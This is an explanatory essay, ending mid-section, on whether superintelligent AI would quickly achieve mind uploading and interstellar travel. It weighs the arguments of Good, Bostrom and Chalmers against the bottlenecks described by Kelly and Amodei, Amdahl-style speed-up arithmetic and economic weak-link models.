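# Whether advanced AI will solve problems such as mind uploading and interstellar travel, and whether such claims can be tested

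## What is claimed about AI, mind uploading and interstellar travel

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would soon exist, and that developments people had expected only in "a million years" (if ever) would then probably come within the next century. More than thirty years later, the heads of the largest AI companies make similar claims, with copying a person's mind into a computer and travelling to other stars as recurring examples. Some critics reply that these projects are not held up by a lack of intelligence. Others object that such claims can never be shown to be wrong.

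Vinge's sentence matters because it gives people a reason to defer problems, which means setting them aside in the expectation that later, more capable AI will solve them. Vinge observed that science-fiction writers used to place their galactic empires millions of years in the future, which was a way of admitting that nobody knew how to get there. He brings the date forward, but he leaves it to the machines to work out how. He expected them to do this through simulation. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speed would gain a similar advantage over humans. The analogy holds only to the extent that thinking can replace physical trials, and much of the dispute over uploading and starflight is about how far it can.

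### Superintelligence and the three singularities

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific research. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes, and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, in a feedback loop Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough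 to tell them how to control it. On that view, people could leave any remaining problems to the machine.

Vinge also distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind, which later writers often fail to do. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as a person does but faster, perhaps a million times faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind also thinks in ways that no sped-up person could. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought much speculation about superintelligence was implicitly about the weak kind. The difference could matter a lot for problems left for future AI to solve, because faster human-like thinking helps less if the solution needs an idea that no human-like mind would have.

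The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological change beyond what people can predict or control. The word covers at least three ideas, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pulled apart:

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so the past century is a poor guide to how much will change in the next. In the strong version progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a forecaster can read off roughly when each new technology will arrive.
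- A horizon of prediction, or "event horizon". Once minds smarter than ours shape events, the future becomes stranger than people can foresee. In the strong version it is absolutely unpredictable, because to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky assigns this sense to Vinge, who wrote of "an opaque wall across the future".
- An intelligence explosion. This is Good's loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs on to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

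Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to forecast the computers of 2099. If machines overtake human intelligence before then, the strong horizon view rules out any such forecast, while the strong explosion view implies that progress will be faster than Moore's law predicts.

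The horizon sense conflicts with claims about uploading and starflight, because anyone who holds that the world after superintelligence is wholly unpredictable cannot also hold that it will contain uploaded minds. Vinge's essay has some of this tension, since it describes an opaque wall but also makes a forecast for the next century. One way to resolve the conflict is to weaken the horizon claim, so that results can be predicted even when methods cannot. A club player cannot say which move Deep Blue will make but can say with some confidence that it will win, and "a superintelligence would achieve uploading" is a forecast of the same type. But the chess forecast is based on a record of games and on the fact that strong players do win at chess, whereas there is no record of superintelligences and nobody has yet uploaded a mind.

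The three senses also explain why people could disagree in 2026 about whether the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said it had not begun, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Their objection concerns the intelligence explosion. The leaders of the payments company Stripe told shareholders that the singularity had started on January 1. Their letter, quoted in ftav's *The silicon god delusion*, cites "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. This claim is about accelerating change, so Stripe's leaders and the Sydney experts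 could both be right.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman described the singularity as gradual, a smooth curve on which wonders become routine. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, with human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Axios noted in August that the industry had not closed Good's loop. AI was automating parts of AI research, but people still chose the goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The claim that "we are in the singularity" may therefore be a fair description of 2026 in one sense and false in another, but neither sense indicates whether uploading is close.

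### What uploading and starflight would be

Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind from the brain to a computer so that memory and personality are preserved. The technical route to it is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain's structure in fine detail and then run a working model of that brain on a computer. An emulation might see, talk and reason like a human being but still fail as an upload because the scan missed whatever held the donor's memories. An app that imitates someone from their diaries and messages may sound like the person, but it contains nothing from their brain. Philosophers dispute whether a perfect copy would be the same person or somebody new who remembers being the original, and better scanning would not obviously settle that. In 2026 uploading remains almost entirely theoretical.

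Interstellar travel means crossing from one star's planetary system to another's. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away. People use the phrase, and looser ones such as "space colonization", for very different undertakings, including sending a small probe past a neighbouring star, sending a ship that carries living people, and the far larger project of settling the galaxy. A base on Mars would count as space colonization but not as interstellar travel. The travellers need not be human. Musk has suggested that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). If uploading worked, it would blur the line between human and machine travellers, since an uploaded person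 would need no air or food.

### Possible, conditional and dated claims

A single sentence about uploading or starflight can carry three separate claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones:

1. X is physically possible.
2. If people build a superintelligence, it will achieve X.
3. X will happen by a given date.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made all three kinds of claim about uploading in one sentence of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He first says that uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle". He then makes a conditional claim, that it faces significant technological and societal challenges "even with powerful AI". Finally, he says that it likely falls outside a window of five to ten years. The window starts when powerful AI arrives, so it has no fixed dates.

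Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into those five to ten years, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan, but he leaves out uploading. His reluctance deserves some weight because he runs a company that sells AI, and nothing else in the essay suggests that he tends to understate what AI will do. However, he is judging how soon uploading could happen, and does not say that powerful AI would never achieve it.

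Claims about starflight are usually less careful. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that humanity will likely be able to spread throughout the galaxy eventually. This goes a little further than physics, because it assumes that people or their successors last long enough to try. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* stays closer to physics, saying that life could flourish throughout the cosmos and that the laws of nature set the ultimate limits. It adds the odd but reasonable point that these limits make the distant future easier to analyse in some ways than the near future. A physicist can work out what the laws allow without knowing who will build what, or when. But even a well-supported claim that something is possible doesn't help predict when it will happen.

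Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made claims of both the other kinds. In an interview that Fortune published in February 2026, he described AI finding new materials that would solve the energy crisis through fusion or better solar power, which would eventually let humanity "travel the stars". This is a conditional claim with several steps, and each could fail even if the earlier ones succeeded. AI might find the materials but fusion might still be too expensive, or cheap energy might arrive and nobody might choose to use it to build starships. Altman makes a broader claim, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Both claims leave a gap between what a superintelligence *could* do and what it *would* do, since people or the machine itself would have to decide to do it.

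Earlier, Hassabis had given a date. He told an interviewer that AGI could bring an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and that he thought this would begin in 2030, as Fortune reported in June 2025. It is unclear whether he meant that the voyages would begin then or only that the era would. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), an interview from May, he expected AGI around 2030, or possibly 2029. If he meant the voyages, humanity would set out for the stars within about a year of building the first AI as capable as people are. His February version, with a "golden era" of discovery in 10 to 15 years and travel to the stars "eventually", is easier to believe and commits him to less.

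Some forecasts of superintelligence have included dates. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. By 1993 the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge responded with specific years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He deserves credit for this, because a forecast of "in thirty years" can be postponed forever. Good's missed date does not refute his conditional claim that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one. Nobody has built such a machine, so that claim remains untested, as does the further claim that it would solve the problems people had left for it.

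A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. It is verifiable if some possible observation would establish it as true.

Proponents and critics of these claims disagree on two questions. The first is whether these problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. Altman calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress, but a critic can accept that superintelligence is coming and still expect it to have to wait for brain scans, test flights and decades in transit. The second is whether anyone can test the claims before superintelligence arrives. A government deciding today whether to fund brain mapping or leave the work to future AI cannot wait until then to find out.

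## The case that a superintelligence would solve whatever physics allows

People who expect a superintelligence to deliver uploading and starflight rarely spell out why it would. Their reasoning, with X standing for the goal, comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. X breaks no law of physics.
2. What people still need in order to achieve X is knowledge and a workable design.
3. A superintelligence would produce knowledge and designs much faster than people do, and better ones.
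4. So a superintelligence would achieve X soon after it came into existence.

The argument is appealing partly because it is so general. Someone can accept it for mind uploading without knowing any neuroscience, because the superintelligence would work that out. The same generality frustrates critics, because when they point to a specific difficulty, proponents reply that a superintelligence would find a way around it.

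The argument combines work by several authors. The third premise goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Nick Bostrom drew the conclusion about uploading and interstellar probes in 2003, and in 2010 David Chalmers argued much more carefully that a superintelligence will exist.

### Good, Bostrom and Chalmers

Good applied his reasoning to machine design, where each machine can design a better one. The reasoning also extends to neuroscience and rocket engineering, since a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual activity outperforms them at those too. But a better rocket can't help design the next one, so rocket engineering lacks the same feedback loop.

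In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it likely that the first superintelligence would "speedily" develop any technology people could then foresee, along with many they could not. His eight examples include mind uploading, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and the revival of people whose bodies cryonics firms keep frozen. Another is space travel, including von Neumann probes, which are interstellar spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

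Bostrom introduces all eight as applications of "mature molecular manufacturing", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such a system. His forecasts for probes and uploading are therefore less independent than they look, because both technologies become harder to achieve if molecular manufacturing proves impossible or slow. The forecasts are also more cautious than "whatever physics allows", since the technologies people can foresee are a small part of what physics permits. Bostrom later generalizes to any problem he can think of, but he writes only that a superintelligence could "either solve or at least help us solve" it, which would be true even if it could only help, as a good research assistant can.

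The same paper contains an early version of the case for deferring problems. Bostrom wrote that people who had a superintelligence, or were about to get one, could delegate "many investigations and decisions" to it. His examples come from ethics and policy. People unsure how to value some outcome could ask the machine how they would have valued it after thinking for a very long time. He warned that the option to "defer many decisions" does not excuse complacency about how people build the machine, since everything may depend on the goal they give it. Anyone who puts off mapping the brain because they expect AI to do it later is going further than Bostrom did, particularly if they do not know when AI will be able to do it.

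Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some challenges will arrive before any superintelligence that reliably does what people want. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. It makes more sense to postpone work on mind uploading and interstellar travel. The stars will still be there, and delaying uploading mainly harms people who die in the meantime.

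Bostrom's forecast assumes that a superintelligence exists. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers whether one will, and he sets out the argument in steps so that opponents have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

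The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, and Chalmers says its most crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence about a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers grants that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects the gains to grow, if anything. He notes that a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, though Turing also had predecessors and colleagues.

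Even a successful intelligence explosion might produce the wrong skill. Chalmers distinguishes the capacity that amplifies itself (G), which might be programming ability, from the capacity people care about (H). An explosion in G leads to an explosion in H only if the two are correlated closely enough. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to meet this condition than happiness, but he leaves open how strong the correlation is. For uploading, H would be something like skill in neuroscience. But H is still a cognitive capacity. The formal argument concludes only that machines would become extremely capable, and it has no premise about how long it takes to scan a brain or build a ship.

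### Why the premises look plausible

The best evidence that uploading breaks no physical law is the brain, a physical system that runs a mind. Chalmers builds two arguments on this. In the emulation argument, the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate well enough to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and the result will be an AI. In the evolutionary argument, natural selection produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

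These arguments support uploading less well than they support AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block hold that a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this part of his case he sets the worry aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. That is enough for a machine meant to do science, but a person considering uploading would also need to know whether the emulation would have a mind. The emulation argument also places brain emulation before superintelligence, as one of the routes to it. Chalmers lists other routes, including machine learning, and emulation could be left to a superintelligence only if one of those succeeded first.

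The brain shows that a physical system can produce a mind, but no known living thing or machine has travelled from one star to another and arrived in working order. The case that interstellar travel is possible therefore has to come from physics alone.

The "soon" in the conclusion depends on two advantages of digital minds. Bostrom observes that once someone has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, so one excellent researcher could quickly become a great many. The other advantage is speed. Chalmers traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the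 next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

Chalmers adds that physical limits would cut the series short, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. The calculation also assumes that chip manufacturing speeds up at the same rate as chip design, which may not hold.

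Supporters also appeal to history. Altman says that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and people today do use technologies that their great-grandparents would have thought absurd. Hassabis treats AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of concept because it solved a 50-year-old problem (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*).

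The historical argument suffers from selection bias, because people remember the supposedly impossible things that became ordinary and forget the ones that never did. The first premise excludes some of these failures, such as perpetual motion machines, but not all of them. Fusion power violates no law of physics, yet engineers have worked on it for decades and Hassabis still lists it among the things to come. Bostrom himself cautioned against using earlier technological breakthroughs to predict how superintelligence will emerge, because he thought it radically different from them. If he is right, those breakthroughs are also an uncertain guide to what a superintelligence would do afterwards.

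### What company leaders have said

Hassabis has described his company's mission as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". In a 2025 interview with *WIRED*, he gave 2030 as the date for colonizing the galaxy. The full quotation, which NDTV printed, contains two conditions. "If everything goes well", AGI would solve "root-node problems", which open the way to many others, such as disease and new sources of energy. The voyages would follow only "if that all happens". Futurism's *Galaxy Brain*, a sceptical reply, compared the 2030 date with his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. By that estimate, AGI had at most an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the new energy sources and voyages would have to come later.

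Altman has made claims about space in two essays, but he doesn't predict interstellar travel in either. In September 2024, he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would put it around the early 2030s. In a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, Altman predicted that triumphs such as "establishing a space colony" and discovering "all of physics" would "eventually become commonplace". Siegler remarked that the vague timelines reduce the risk of under-delivering.

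Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman was slightly more definite. Imagining what people might have discovered by 2035, he wrote that "maybe" they would start colonizing space the year after they solved high-energy physics. A settlement in orbit or on Mars would count as colonizing space. The closest he came to describing mind uploading was a "true high-bandwidth" interface between brains and computers, which some people would choose to plug into while keeping their biological brains.

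Musk's statements are mainly about who should travel beyond Earth. In a 2014 tweet quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else. By October 2026 he was presenting that role as a possible form of success, provided superintelligence spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK. By December he had qualified this again, declining in a podcast interview to reduce humanity to a bootloader, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). He reasoned that nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable, whereas humans have proved themselves on Earth and could serve as civilization's backup.

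None of this is a forecast that a superintelligence would work out how to reach another star. Musk did mention that SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit and has never had to move one to avoid an alien spacecraft. If superintelligence leads quickly to self-copying probes, and other civilizations built a superintelligence long ago, some of their probes might have reached us by now. Musk guesses that aliens find humans too primitive to be worth visiting. There may also be no aliens, in which case the absence of probes is not evidence of how hard the journey is.

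### Problems that stay hard for any computer

A goal can be physically possible and still be out of reach because nobody could ever compute how to achieve it. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion different round trips, and each extra city multiplies the number. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but nobody has found one that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, in which case a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

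The writer Ramez Naam turned this into an objection to the intelligence explosion. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes the objection at length and tries to rebut it. Naam supposed that designing a mind might be a problem of the same kind. In his example, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a research team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. If the difficulty of the design grows with the square of the intelligence aimed at, a designer of intelligence I can build a successor of intelligence 2√I in the same time. The successive machines then have intelligences of 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and they never pass 4. In another post, Naam said that a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure seems to assume that a team can build only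 its own equal, although this team built a machine twice as intelligent as itself, but intelligence still levels off when the figure is corrected.

This seriously challenges the proportionality thesis, but it casts much less doubt on what a superintelligence could do once it existed. A machine with four times the research ability of the entire team that made it would still be a formidable scientist. The ceiling of 4 also depends on every generation having the same time and hardware. Gwern objects that a capable machine would acquire more of both, as humans have done by taking control of a large share of the biosphere's energy.

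The broader objection is that most useful tasks are computationally hard, so even a brilliant machine would solve only slightly larger problems than people can and would change little. Gwern's main reply is that hardness theorems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which engineers rarely need. By 2007, programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities worldwide that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, or less than 500 extra metres per 1,000 kilometres.

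Protein folding is another example. Naam named it as a field in which some important problems are exponentially difficult. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, according to Lichtenberg. It did this by learning from proteins whose shapes biologists had already determined, without a fast exact solution to every conceivable folding problem.

Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. Gwern gives the example of the US National Security Agency, which often hasn't needed to break the mathematics behind a code because it could intercept a computer in the post or steal the key. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that any such mathematical limit might well apply to human brains too. To outdo people, a machine would need only better rules of thumb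 than those evolution gave them.

Chaos is a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so better data extends forecasts only a little. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, even a superintelligence with measurements a thousand times more precise could forecast only about twenty days further ahead.

The usual answer to the difficulty of predicting unstable processes is a remark that Gwern attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, through a paraphrase by Dyson, that people will predict the stable processes and "we shall control" the unstable ones. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a palm will be pointing in a minute if left alone, but small, frequent corrections can keep it upright. A spacecraft can correct its course in the same way. An emulated brain would not need to predict what its donor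 would have said on a particular day. Chalmers asks only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

An approximate solution may not be good enough for uploading, however. A route that is 0.05% too long does no harm, but nobody knows whether a brain copied with 0.05% of its connections wrong would be the same person with a slightly worse memory or somebody quite different. The answer presumably depends on which connections are wrong, and no theorem about computation settles it. Complexity and chaos do refute the literal claim that a superintelligence could do whatever physics allows, since it could not forecast next year's weather day by day or find the perfect solution to every design problem. But they give little reason to think that it could not achieve uploading or starflight.

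### Which premise carries the most weight

Few people dispute the first premise for uploading or for some form of interstellar travel. The third premise is close to true by definition, because a superintelligence is, in part, a machine that is far better than people at scientific research. Someone can still doubt that anybody will ever build one, and the proportionality thesis is a good claim to question first.

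The second premise is that what people still need is knowledge and a design. This is plainly true of a mathematical proof, which consists of nothing else, but it is far from obvious for a starship, and Good, Bostrom and Chalmers offer little argument for it. Bostrom calls faster progress in every other field an "immediate consequence" of a superintelligence's skill at research. Progress would speed up somewhat in any field that research is holding back, but problems would be solved "speedily" only if research were nearly the only thing holding the field back. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, even instantaneous thought would only double its speed.

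Altman's account of what limits progress is broader because it includes energy as well as intelligence. He describes the two as "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen". To provide that ability, he imagines humanoid robots that dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots. He concedes that people may have to make the first million "the old-fashioned way".

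## The case that experiments, construction and time would set the pace

Critics argue that a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would not learn a million times faster, because knowledge comes from experiments as well as from thought. A researcher with perfect ideas would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and robots that build other robots would still need time to put up each factory. Critics can make this argument even if they accept that people lack only knowledge and a design for uploading or starflight.

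### Thinkism

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. More data requires more experiments, and these take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He applies the same reasoning to Good's loop, arguing that inventing a better mind also takes trial and error.

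The collider example overstates the case, because thought alone can sometimes get something new out of old data. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured more than fifty years earlier. But thought alone can't do this reliably, and most physicists believed Einstein's theory only after new observations supported it.

Kelly anticipates the objection that machines could simulate cells and atoms instead of waiting for real ones. He answers that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out. Researchers have to compare the simulation with the real process to learn whether the missing detail matters, so they still have to wait for that process. Leaving things out is often harmless, though. Astronomers can calculate in seconds where Jupiter will be in a century while ignoring its weather, because they know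 the weather has no noticeable effect on the orbit. Researchers know much less about what they can leave out of a model of an ageing cell.

Kelly has no doubt that a very capable AI would speed up science. He denies only that discoveries would follow within the hour, day or year, and few of the people he disagrees with have a case that depends on such speed. His argument works against the claim that a superintelligence would deliver uploading in its first week, but it can't be used to judge whether the wait would be five years or five hundred.

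### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei has tried to estimate the wait, at least for biology. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei thinks people should ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do or that it needs alongside it:

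- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and chemical reactions take the time they take. Many experiments are also serial steps, meaning that each must wait for the one before it, so adding workers or machines does not shorten the sequence.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Chaotic systems, for example, would stay hard to predict.
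- Constraints from humans. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which work.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit it erases.

He considers only the last of these limits absolute. He expects the others only to delay progress until intelligence finds ways around them, for example by inventing a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

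His estimate for biology rests on his view that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. This is decent evidence that a shortage of cleverness delayed that discovery, although it is much easier to spot a missed discovery in hindsight than to find the next one.

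He bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years on that tenfold increase. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are compatible because many lines of research can run at once, even if each has a minimum duration. If a line of research needs three year-long animal studies, each based on the last, it takes at least three years, but a thousand laboratories could finish a thousand such lines in that time.

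Amodei applies the same compression to neuroscience, and he says uploading likely falls outside the five-to-ten-year window. This implies that uploading needs more than 50 to 100 years of neuroscience at the ordinary pace, unless the delay comes from society. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, in which case the window would end between 2031 and 2036. He gives no date for uploading after that, and he doesn't say which of his five factors would delay it.

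A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that, for most of these bottlenecks, nobody can be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. That is fair, but it would be equally unjustified to be confident that they can.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI can speed up a share p of a project by a factor s, while the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/s for the faster part. The whole project therefore speeds up by

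1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) credits this rule to Amdahl, who published it in 1967 as a limit on what extra computer processors can achieve. Amodei assumes AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed, which gives the following results:

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
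| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the 90% row, going from a hundredfold faster AI to an infinitely fast one barely helps. Halving the time taken by the tenth of the project that faster AI doesn't speed up would help far more, because it would raise the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 20. A superintelligence working on uploading should therefore spend much of its effort on making the experiments shorter or fewer.

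*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI that helps design computer chips. If design takes a fifth of the total time, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. Real projects are seldom the single queue of tasks that the formula assumes. The paper notes that a project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. If a finished design would have had to wait for a scheduled review anyway, finishing it earlier saves no time.

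The share p is also a guess. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI agents can speed up and that the other 10% is a serial chain of insights. This caps the speedup at about tenfold, which the paper presents as a match for Amodei's forecast. But for Kelly and Amodei, the part that is hard to speed up is mainly the experiments, while the paper treats experiments as the easy part and ideas as the slow part. If opposite assumptions lead to the same tenfold gain, the match is weak support for either. Slow insight is also an odd limit to put on a superintelligence, because a mind that reached each insight sooner would shorten the chain, although adding more agents wouldn't.

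### Weak links

Economists make a version of this argument about output instead of time. In a model by Michael Kremer, the weakest part of a process holds back the whole. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the model was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

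Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned the idea into a calculation. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from one set of tasks makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, it does not. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output then grows by a factor of

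(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

They use this to estimate the effect of AI doing a third of the economy's work, their stand-in for all cognitive labour. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in that third would raise GDP by only 18% (the formula gives nearly 19%). With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the expression becomes 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in the speed-up formula.

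The 18% figure is a poor guide to whether anyone could upload a mind. It measures the value of everything an economy produces, and a laboratory could succeed at uploading in a year when GDP hardly changed. The value of σ also comes from evidence about the economy as a whole, and in a particular research project, thought might replace experiments more or less easily than that value implies.

The small gain also depends on people continuing to do the other two-thirds of the work. When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread and help produce new ideas, growth accelerates for decades. In their fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have. Incomes in the model then become infinite shortly before 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every essential task. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation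 to come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario (about 10% in the March draft). For uploading and interstellar travel, the equivalent question is how soon machines could do the physical work of research and construction.

### Four ways around the wait

People who expect faster progress have four main proposals for removing different kinds of delay: run experiments in parallel, simulate them, design better ones, and build robots to carry them out. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make all four in their Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion.

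Running experiments in parallel saves time when none of them depends on another's result. If ten methods of preserving brain tissue each need a month of testing, ten laboratories can test them all in one month instead of ten. When one result determines the next experiment, researchers can sometimes avoid waiting by starting a follow-up for each possible result. If an experiment has five possible results, they can begin all five follow-ups before the result is known and discard four of them. But the number of possibilities grows quickly, and five rounds with five possible results each have 3,125 possible sequences of results. The method also fails whenever the result is one that nobody thought of.

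Simulation can replace an experiment if scientists already know the rules the real system follows. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using it this way in materials science, biochemistry and robotics, among other fields. Scientists would still need experiments to establish the rules and to check the simulation. A simulated brain would not reveal how real neurons change during learning if nobody had measured that first. The simulation can also be slow. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* counts physical systems among inherently serial problems, in which a computer has to work out each moment from the one before. Faster processors would bring the answer sooner, but a million extra processors may not.

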